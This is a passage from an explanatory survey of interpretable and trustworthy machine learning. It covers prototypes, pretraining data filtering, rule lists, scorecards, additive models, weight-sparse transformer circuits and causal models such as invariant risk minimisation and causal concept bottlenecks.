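People can also use a small selection of examples to understand the data, whether or not a model trains on it. Such representative examples are called prototypes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Bien and Tibshirani in which each prototype covers the examples within a set distance of it. The computer looks for the selection with the lowest cost:

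cost = examples not covered by their own class + examples covered by a wrong class + λ · number of prototypes

The second term counts an example more than once if several wrong prototypes cover it. The number λ is the penalty for each extra prototype, so it also determines how small a group can be and still appear in the summary. Suppose one prototype could cover all 25 waterbirds on land without covering any landbirds. Adding it lowers the objective by 25 and raises it by λ, so if λ is 30, the summary contains no waterbird on land.

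Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their method first chooses prototypes that resemble the dataset as a whole but not each other. It then finds places where examples are much more or less common in the data than among the prototypes, and picks varied examples from there. For one dog breed, the criticisms included dogs in costumes. In the bird data, they could include the waterbirds on land that the prototypes left out.

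In a pilot study, people had to assign a new animal picture to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with a random selection and 56% with all the pictures. A short selection may be more useful than the full dataset, but the evidence is weak because only three or four people took part, as Jitkrittum (2017) pointed out in slides on the paper.

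Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built prototypes into a language model called PRISM, which has up to 1.6 billion parameters. Here a prototype is a list of numbers that training pulls towards a cluster of similar positions in the training text. The largest model has 16,384 of them. To predict a token, PRISM compares its last hidden values with every prototype and keeps the few most similar ones. The scores for the next token are then

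scores = a₁ · W p₁ + … + aₖ · W pₖ + W r

where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ its similarity to the hidden values, W the output weights, and r whatever the prototypes leave unexplained. One prototype responds to phrases like "build a sense of" and raises the scores of "purpose" and "belonging". A reader can look up the training passages closest to it.

PRISM's average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matching ordinary models. Its prototypes also affect the output. When Ley and colleagues weakened 86 prototypes they had linked to sexual content, a judge model's average rating for sexual content in the output fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of text quality.

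The prototypes are a less informative summary of the training text than their number suggests, because more than half of them represent word forms and grammar, according to *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025). The prototypes are also only at the output, so they don't explain how the earlier layers computed the hidden values. A passage close to an active prototype may not have caused the prediction. Testing this would require removing the passage and retraining the model, and *PRISM* leaves most such tests to future work.

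### Filtering the training text of language models

Software can remove documents on a chosen subject from the hundreds of millions that a language model learns from, which are too many for anyone to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. A second filter, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts, could then clear flagged documents that were harmless.

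The stricter version used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and found no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the filtered subject, and this effect withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had seldom withstood more than a few hundred steps.

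Filters also remove harmless text. In the final training stage, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. The second filter classified nearly half of these as acceptable, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

Later work suggests that filtering could become more effective. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and also trained the model at intervals to predict such text badly. To match an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as one that had only been filtered.

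A filter gives an inspector evidence about what a model did not learn from, which is hard to get from the weights, but it does not establish what the model can do. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

Filtering also leaves the network as hard to interpret as before. The models trained on filtered data have the same architecture and number of parameters (6.9 billion) as the unfiltered one, and a bird classifier trained on 224 pictures has as many weights as one trained on 4,795. A smaller dataset may make the choice between models more arbitrary, because fewer examples rule out fewer candidate models. Designers have to restrict the model itself to make it interpretable.

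## Limiting a model to short rules, additive scores or few connections

A designer can make a model smaller by charging it for every part it uses. Training then minimises

L(θ) + λ · (number of parts)

where L is the usual loss and a part may be a rule, a term in a sum or a connection between neurons. A larger λ gives a shorter model. Some methods set a maximum number of parts instead. Either way, training now has a reason to prefer the simpler of two equally accurate models.

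### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, a program that searches for the best such list. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone would reoffend within two years:

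1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences fails the first rule but meets the second, so the prediction is yes. At 24, the same person with the same record would meet none of the rules, and the prediction would be no. The rules also predict yes for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but no for a woman of the same age and record. Anyone can see these differences and object to them, but nobody outside the company can do so with COMPAS, because its formula is secret.

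CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus λ for each rule. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least five more people in every thousand. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but the program can discard most of them early. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35, and the first three rules of another list already misclassify 34% of all defendants. Later rules can't undo those errors, because the first matching rule decides. Every list that begins this way therefore scores at least 0.34 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355, and the program can drop them all. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves that it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions the program was allowed to use. It is still useful, because when a quick search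 fails to find an accurate short list, one may still exist.

On held-out defendants, the rule lists predicted reoffending with 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS with 66.0%. Random forests did about as well. All three were wrong about a third of the time, so their similar accuracy may be due more to the difficulty of predicting reoffending from such records than to any strength of rule lists. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are not causal models and that nobody should use them to make policy.

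### Point scores

Doctors have used point scores for decades, often with points that experts chose or that someone rounded from a regression. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, fit the points to data directly. Their program minimises the sum over patients of

log(1 + exp(−y · (score + c)/m))

where y is 1 for a malignant lesion and −1 for a benign one, and c and m are constants that turn points into a risk. At most k items may have points, and the points must be whole numbers from −5 to 5.

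Rounding the weights of an ordinary sparse regression to whole numbers works badly. In an example from the FasterRisk paper, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. This erases the differences between the first three weights and drops the last three items. Multiplying by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which preserves more of the differences. FasterRisk tries many such multipliers and starts from many different sets of items that fit almost equally well.

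It therefore returns multiple scorecards to choose from. Here are two for breast lesions in patients who had a biopsy. A circumscribed margin is a sharply defined edge, and a spiculated one has spikes radiating from it.

| Item | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated margin | 2 | 2 |
| Aged 45 or over | | 1 |
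| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

A 65-year-old with an oval lesion whose edge is neither circumscribed nor spiculated scores −2 + 3 = 1 on the first card, which the table under the card converts to a 42.4% risk of cancer. On the second card, the same patient scores 1 + 3 = 4, for a risk of 57.9%. The two cards perform almost equally well on test data, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. Liu and colleagues regard the choice as an advantage, since doctors can pick the card that fits their knowledge. The differing risks for this patient are another example of the Rashomon effect, but the reason for the disagreement is visible, because only the first card subtracts points for an oval shape.

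Short models are also easy to check. The first card's table gives 71.4% for every score of 5 or more, but a reader with a pocket calculator can use the formula behind it to get about 89% for the highest possible score, 9.

### One curve for each input

On the second card, age contributes nothing below 45, one point from 45 to 59 and four points from 60. This is a curve with two steps. With more thresholds the steps become finer, and the scorecard turns into an additive model:

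score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a curve that depends on one input, so a person can plot it and compare it with what they know, as doctors did with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. The plots represent the whole model exactly, so a reader can calculate a patient's score by finding the height of each curve at that patient's value and adding the heights.

The best-known program for fitting these curves is the explainable boosting machine. Like other boosting methods, it adds up many small trees, but each tree may use only one input. The program cycles through the inputs, making a small correction with each. Adding up all the trees for income gives the income curve.

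An additive score can't represent some patterns. For example, the lender's four-neuron network flags an application if exactly one of two documents mentions a debt. Let f(1) and g(1) be the two documents' contributions to the score when they mention a debt, and f(0) and g(0) their contributions when they don't. Then f(1) + g(0) and f(0) + g(1) should be high, and f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) should be low. But both pairs of scores add up to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), so no choice of curves can work. Adding a term that depends on both documents solves the problem, and a person can still inspect that term as a small table or a coloured map. Designers have to limit the number of such terms, because even the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs.

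### What readability costs on tables

Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. Rudin, who co-wrote CORELS and FasterRisk, disputes this for data whose columns have a clear meaning. In the 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin suggests that he was thinking of linear models and unoptimised trees. Rudin also uses the Rashomon effect to argue for simplicity, because if a great many models are nearly as good as the best, a simple one is likely to be among them.

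The pneumonia results fit Rudin's view, since the additive model did slightly better than a random forest, but they concern one dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It measures how much accuracy people lose by choosing one interpretable model over another, but it cannot settle the dispute because it includes no neural networks, random forests or other opaque models as a baseline. It cites a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off.

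How these methods compare depends on the task. On the 137 datasets where the target was a number, explainable boosting machines ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom and did worst where the true relationship was far from a straight line. When a single input was strongly correlated with the target, all the methods did about equally well. On the 79 datasets where the target was one of two classes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them. On those datasets, choosing a short tree over a set of curves would often have made little difference to performance.

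A strict limit on length hurt performance on larger datasets. Symbolic regression fell behind the other methods as the number of examples grew, and giving it more time did not help. Its formulas stayed very short, probably because the rule for choosing between them penalised length too heavily for them to capture the finer patterns that more data reveals.

Finding a short model can also take more computing time. A program that searches for the best sparse tree produced much smaller trees than the usual step-by-step method, with only slightly lower accuracy, but took roughly 100 times as long.

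Rudin seems to be mostly right about tables with meaningful columns, as long as the readable model can use curves for individual columns and a few pairs of columns. The same does not hold for images and text. For example, no single pixel has a steady relationship with whether a picture shows a bird, so a model that adds up one curve per pixel would be close to useless.

### Short models with obscure inputs

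The breast cancer cards have only five lines each, but most people could not fill one in. A radiologist first has to do the hardest part of the work, judging from the image whether the margin is spiculated, and two radiologists may disagree. If a neural network made that judgment instead, the points would still be easy to add up, but nobody would know why the network had entered 2 points for the margin.

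Arithmetic can also make inputs obscure. Billa and colleagues included a method that adds squares and products of the original columns before fitting a linear model. It was more accurate than plain linear regression but harder to read. If a formula contains income multiplied by age, for instance, a reader can't tell how an extra year of age changes the result without knowing the person's income.

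In the extreme case of a neural network's last layer, a designer could cut the weighted sum to five terms, but they would still be unnamed hidden values, because the penalty depends only on the number of terms. To make a language model readable this way, the designer would have to limit every step between the words and the output.

### Networks with almost all their weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe work at OpenAI that limited the connections in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the transformers on Python code. After each ordinary update, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and reduced the number gradually, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest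 models kept about one weight in 1,000.

Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places. Spreading a concept over many neurons, as in superposition, uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. The researchers also mildly limited activations, letting about one in four be nonzero.

To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every unit a switch, then trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active units low, while the model's weights stayed fixed. A switched-off unit is frozen at its average value over the training data rather than at zero, so it still supplies its usual background signal but carries no information about the current input.

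At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. The researchers also ran the reverse test, freezing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network running, and the model failed at the task. A network with two duplicate circuits would have passed the first test but not this one, because the second copy could still have done the task.

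### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that matches the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which the network's layers read and write, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

In the first of the circuit's two steps, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One, the detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

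The second step uses attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones in a transformer. Each earlier token has a key, which affects how strongly later tokens draw on it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The detector supplies the key, so the last token draws mainly on the opening quotation mark. The classifier supplies the value. The model closes the string with a double quotation mark if the last token receives a positive number, and a single one if the number is negative.

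The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Some of the components also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so their labels are accurate for this task but not always in other contexts. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

Another of the three led to a testable prediction. To choose between closing a list with one bracket or two, a model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore tend to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence that the explanation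 is faithful than the small size of a circuit is, because the researchers tested the complete model on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

### Whether the circuit is the model's own

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third the advantage was slight and not all the sparse models had it. Drori then searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. Switching off enough units can apparently produce a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

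Searching for a circuit can also produce the wrong explanation for a model's real behaviour. In one task, a sentence names two people and the model must end it with a pronoun for the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, presumably because they chose the pronoun that did not fit the second name. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have worked differently.

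Drori set units to zero instead of their mean, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. He attributes the problem to the method used to find circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing units at their mean is an imperfect test.

Comparing circuits between models is also difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to share many attention components when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important ones. With random tie-breaking, this overlap fell sharply, and the overlap in connections between components was sometimes close to chance.

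### Explaining one weight at a time

With so few weights left, researchers can study what each one does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automate this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They delete one weight and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and writes a short program meant to identify where the weight matters. One such program just checks for the words "import" and "from".

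They then test the program on new text. Restoring the weight only at the positions the program picks out should undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should undo at most 25%. The program may pick out no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a program that picked every position would pass. Their stricter measure requires a weight's average score to pass reliably over ten separate samples of text.

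| Model | Passes on new text | Passes the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. The OpenAI model's higher score may come partly from code, which is more regular than prose. Even in that model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the stricter test. Some of these weights may have a clear purpose that these programs cannot express, since the programs seldom look more than two or three tokens away. When a weight passes, its explanation covers when it matters but not what it computes.

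### The price in computing

The sparse and dense models in OpenAI's comparison predicted code equally well, but according to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as a dense model of similar ability. This is mainly because graphics chips get their speed from fetching and multiplying numbers in solid blocks, and when nonzero weights are scattered, most of each block is zeros. So for language, the trade-off that Rudin disputes is real, because a readable model given the same amount of computing would be much worse.

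The researchers also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Barez and colleagues still listed size and cost as open problems in November 2026. The OpenAI team does not expect anyone to train a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

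One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to help interpret a dense one. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with converters that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect, and the team describes both as preliminary.

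Another option is to limit how many neurons are active, rather than how many connections the model has. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which only eight can be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance. The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons, so readability again reduced efficiency, though apparently by far less. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for a large model.

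Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

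## Building cause and effect into a predictor

People can misjudge what would happen if they acted on a model, even when it is short enough to read in full. Training sets each weight to whatever improves the predictions, whether or not the input causes the outcome, but readers tend to treat an input with a large weight as something worth changing. Some designers therefore build assumptions about cause and effect into the model.

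### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, giving its value from its direct causes and outside influences. Suppose smoking causes cancer and cancer causes coughing. Let S, C and K be 1 if a person smokes, has cancer and coughs, and 0 otherwise. Each u is a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything the model leaves out:

S ← 1 if u₁ < 0.3, otherwise 0

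C ← 1 if u₂ < 0.01 + 0.09 · S, otherwise 0

K ← 1 if u₃ < 0.2 + 0.6 · C, otherwise 0

In an example causal model, 30% of people smoke, and cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. Coughing affects 80% of people with cancer and 20% of people without it. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, stress that the equations in such a model are assignments, so one cannot rearrange them like algebraic equations to solve for the cause.

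Overall, 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7% of people have cancer. Among those who do not cough, the share is much lower:

(0.037 × 0.2) / (0.037 × 0.2 + 0.963 × 0.8) = 0.95%

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model, which means replacing that variable's line and leaving the others unchanged. If a medicine stops all coughing, the third line becomes K ← 0. The first two lines stay the same, so 3.7% of people still have cancer. In the usual notation, P(C = 1 | K = 0) is the probability of cancer in someone observed not to cough, and P(C = 1 | do(K = 0)) is the probability of cancer when an intervention stops the coughing. The corresponding probabilities for smoking are equal because nothing in this model affects both smoking and cancer. The cancer rate is 1% among non-smokers and would be 1% if nobody smoked.

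A logistic regression trained to predict cancer from smoking and coughing would multiply the odds of cancer by 11 if a person smokes and by 16 if the person coughs. An attribution that ranked coughing first would be faithful to the model, since changing that input moves the score most. But a reader could easily conclude that cough medicine prevents cancer. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) uses nearly the same example to warn against this reading.

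The predictions also fail once everyone takes the medicine. With nobody coughing, the regression gives smokers a 2.7% risk and others 0.25%, although the true rates are still 10% and 1%. A model that used only smoking would have been less accurate before the medicine, but it would still be right afterwards.

### Keeping only what holds in every environment

Designers who do not know the causes can look for relations that stay the same across environments, which are the settings the data came from, such as different hospitals or years. Suppose only 10% of patients at a second hospital smoke, and an outbreak of colds has given a cough to half of its patients who do not have cancer. The table compares the cancer rates at the two hospitals.

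| Inputs used | Patients compared | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Smoking | Smokers | 10% | 10% |
| Coughing | Those who cough | 13.3% | 3.0% |
| Both | Smokers who cough | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Only the rate given smoking is the same in both (for non-smokers, 1%). Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests every subset of the inputs in this way and returns the inputs that all the passing subsets share, in this case smoking. If its assumptions hold, the result contains only direct causes, apart from a chance of error that the user sets in advance.

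The method needs environments that differ enough. If the second hospital had as many smokers as the first, the overall cancer rate would be 3.7% in both, so the empty subset of inputs would also pass. Because the empty subset has no input in common with smoking, the method would identify no causes. The number of subsets also doubles with each added input, reaching about a billion at 30 inputs, and pixels are not sensible candidates for causes.

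Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends the idea to neural networks. It splits the network into a part φ that computes features from the raw input and a final step w that turns the features into a prediction. If Lₑ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w ∘ φ), on condition that in every environment e, no other final step w′ gives a lower Lₑ(w′ ∘ φ)

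In the example, coughing multiplies the odds of cancer by 16 in the first hospital and by 4 in the second. No single weight on coughing is best in both, so φ must omit it. Smoking multiplies the odds by 11 in both, so φ can keep it. Checking the condition exactly would require a second optimisation inside the first, so in practice software penalises violations instead.

### Where invariance goes wrong

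The relation that stays stable is not always the one this condition requires. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a network that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic damage at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied, and possible reasons included room lighting and worn cameras. Here the disease affects the photograph, so a damaged retina looks much the same at every clinic after allowing for the lighting. Invariant risk minimisation instead requires the probability of disease given the photograph to be stable, but that probability changes if the disease is more common at one clinic than at another.

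Wang and Veitch compare five definitions of invariance, which often contradict each other. They prove that under their assumptions the causal structure must belong to one of three families, and relying on the direct causes of the label is the right aim in only one of them. For other structures, even a model that finds the invariant part of the data may not be guaranteed to do well in a new environment.

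Stability across the training environments can also be a coincidence. A counterexample in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) is equivalent to diagnosing patients at sites whose instruments each add a different offset to the reading. A case is positive if the true quantity, before the offset, is at least zero. The two training sites have offsets of 1 and 2, but their patients also differ in a way that exactly hides the offsets, so positive cases have the same range of readings at both sites, and so do negative ones. A cut-off of 1.5 therefore classifies every case at these sites correctly. At a new site with no offset, the readings of positive cases run from 0 to 2, and the same cut-off misses three-quarters of them.

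Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tested what happens when a method assumes the wrong structure. Their networks had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in coloured images. Colour matched the class in 90% and 80% of images in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation scored 21.3%, below the 27.2% of ordinary training, but this gap is weak evidence because scores varied by more than 10 points between random seeds. Every method scored below the 50% expected from guessing, including Behnam and Wang's own, which chooses between three kinds of invariance and reached 45.2%.

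Wang and Veitch concluded from earlier benchmarks that no invariance method consistently beats ordinary training. In their own experiments, invariant risk minimisation stayed within half a point of ordinary training on three collections of photographs and drawings in DomainBed, a benchmark suite from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

### A causal graph inside the network

Designers can instead build causal relationships into the model. De Felice and colleagues do this with a concept bottleneck model, a type of model that predicts named concepts and then predicts the output from them. Their version, C²BM, arranges the concepts and the output in a causal graph and predicts each node from its direct causes. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds directly into the output, so smoking and coughing would both appear as reasons for a cancer prediction.

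An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network, first turns the image or record into a separate list of numbers Uᵢ for each node. Nodes without causes in the graph get their values straight from their lists. The value of every other node is a weighted sum over its direct causes:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ · Vⱼ

A small network computes the weights θᵢⱼ from Uᵢ, so they differ from case to case. If the graph has smoking and asbestos as the causes of cancer, the equation for cancer might be 0.4 × smoking + 0.1 × asbestos for one patient and 0.1 × smoking + 0.5 × asbestos for another. Training adjusts the encoder and the small networks together to maximize the probability of all the nodes' labels.

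Each equation is easy to read for a single patient, but an opaque network generates it. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function, regardless of which graph it uses. This helps accuracy, but it also means the graph does little to restrict the predictions. The researchers claim only to approximate the results of the true equations, not to have found the equations themselves.

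### Why data leave arrows open

Ordinary records are often not enough to determine the whole graph. Suppose someone reverses both arrows in the example, so that coughing causes cancer and cancer causes smoking. Let 22.2% of people cough, and let cancer affect 13.3% of those who cough and 0.95% of the rest. Let 81.1% of people with cancer smoke, and 28.0% of people without it. Up to rounding, this model produces the same records in the same proportions as the original, so they can't be told apart with any amount of such data. But the reversed model implies that a medicine that stopped all coughing would cut the cancer rate from 3.7% to 0.95%.

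A third graph, in which cancer causes both smoking and coughing, fits the data equally well. In all three graphs, smoking and coughing are related, but become unrelated once we know who has cancer. A fourth graph, in which smoking and coughing each cause cancer, does not fit. It implies that smokers cough no more than other people, but in the records 26% of smokers cough, compared with 20.6% of non-smokers. Data can therefore show which variables are directly connected and rule out some causal directions, while leaving others open.

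De Felice and colleagues run a standard search program that finds the connections and leaves a connection's direction open when the data do not determine it. For each open connection, they give a language model relevant documents and ask it ten times which way the causation runs, or whether the connection is spurious. They take the most common answer.

An arrow settled this way is based on what people have written about the subject, not on new measurements. For smoking and cancer that is reasonable, because the literature includes evidence that the records lack. Asking ten times reduces random variation in the answers, but doesn't help if the documents share a mistake or nobody has studied the question. An experiment would give better evidence where one is possible.

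Five of the test datasets came from published networks with known graphs, which makes it possible to count the wrong connections:

| Dataset | True connections | Wrong in an ordinary bottleneck | Wrong after the search | Wrong after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

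Most of the improvement over an ordinary bottleneck came from the search. The language model helped greatly on one network, apparently because the search had left the direction of its arrows undecided, and hardly at all on the two largest. The test may also overstate how much a language model would help with a new problem, because these networks appeared between 1988 and 2005 and its training data probably included descriptions of them.

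### Accuracy, corrections, bias and fairness

On nine datasets, C²BM's accuracy was within three percentage points of an opaque network's, sometimes above and sometimes below. On chest X-rays, for example, it detected collapsed lungs with 80.5% accuracy, compared with the opaque network's 80.0%. When De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from the Asia data, the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck with a linear output fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while C²BM scored 70.8%. C²BM reached that score because its weights carried information from the input that bypassed the named concepts, so the concepts explained its predictions less completely.

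The graph is more clearly useful when a person corrects a concept. In an ordinary bottleneck, when a doctor changes "smoker" from no to yes, only that value and the output change. In C²BM, the correction also updates every concept further down the graph. Accuracy on those concepts rose with fewer corrections than in the other models.

The arrows also limit what a correction can do. A doctor who corrects a concept is usually reporting a fact about the patient rather than changing the patient. Learning that someone coughs should raise the probability of cancer from 3.7% to 13.3%, but a network that passes corrections only from causes to effects won't change its cancer prediction. This matters less for De Felice and colleagues, who made corrections from the top of the graph downwards.

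Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, pass corrections through a graph differently, by combining a network's predictions with exact calculations on the graph. Their model did about as well as five others on ordinary test data, and made much better use of corrections on inputs unlike the training data. Chen and Zhao assume that someone supplies the right graph and that no hidden variable affects two of the variables in it.

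De Felice and colleagues tested whether a graph can remove a shortcut by colouring every odd digit green in training and every even digit green in the test. All the models, including C²BM, failed because their encoders had learned the colour. When someone supplied the true digit, C²BM judged whether it was odd or even with about 90% accuracy, the largest improvement of any model, because the language model had deleted the graph's connection from colour. This success is modest because the digit alone determines whether it is odd or even.

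The fairness test used photographs of celebrities and invented labels. A biased manager counts attractive applicants as "qualified", and hires those who are qualified and have a pointy nose. De Felice and colleagues measured how far attractiveness affected hiring with the causal concept effect, which Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, define as

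E[ f | do(concept = 1) ] − E[ f | do(concept = 0) ]

where f is the model's output. Fixing "qualified" at one value for everybody brought this effect to exactly 0% in C²BM. In an ordinary bottleneck with a linear output it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because attractiveness had its own direct connection to hiring.

The zero follows from the graph, in which the only path from attractiveness to hiring runs through "qualified". It is the effect of changing the concept named "attractive", not the photograph. The encoder still receives the face, and the weights that the encoder helps to set could depend on the face's attractiveness. To check for this, an auditor would also need to change the photographs.

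### Training a network to match a causal model

Interchange intervention training leaves a network's architecture as it is and trains its internal values to act like the variables of a causal model that someone has written down. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a tiny network that should answer yes only if both its inputs, a and b, are 1:

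h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The network outputs yes if the score is above zero, and it is right for all four possible inputs. In the causal model, one variable copies a, another copies b, and the output is yes if both are 1. The researchers want h₁ to act as the first variable and h₂ as the second.

To test this, they run the network on one input, such as a = 0 and b = 1, but replace h₁ with the value it has for another input, such as a = 1 and b = 0. The same swap in the causal model makes both variables 1, so the answer should be yes. The network's score is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so it answers no. Of the 32 possible swaps, it gets six wrong. Training then lowers

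Σ ℓ( network's output after the swap, causal model's output after the swap )

over pairs of inputs. A single update is enough here to correct all 32. If this loss reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to describe how the network responds to every such swap.

No ordinary input would produce h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5 together. That would normally be an objection to the test, but here the training includes such swaps.

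In a larger experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit indicated which of the other three was the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain corners during training but did in the test. A network trained the ordinary way scored 99.1% on the training images and 0% on the test, while one trained with interchange training scored 93.9% on the test. Most of that gain depended on swapping values between corners, which taught the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appeared. Without those swaps, the test score was 0.09%.

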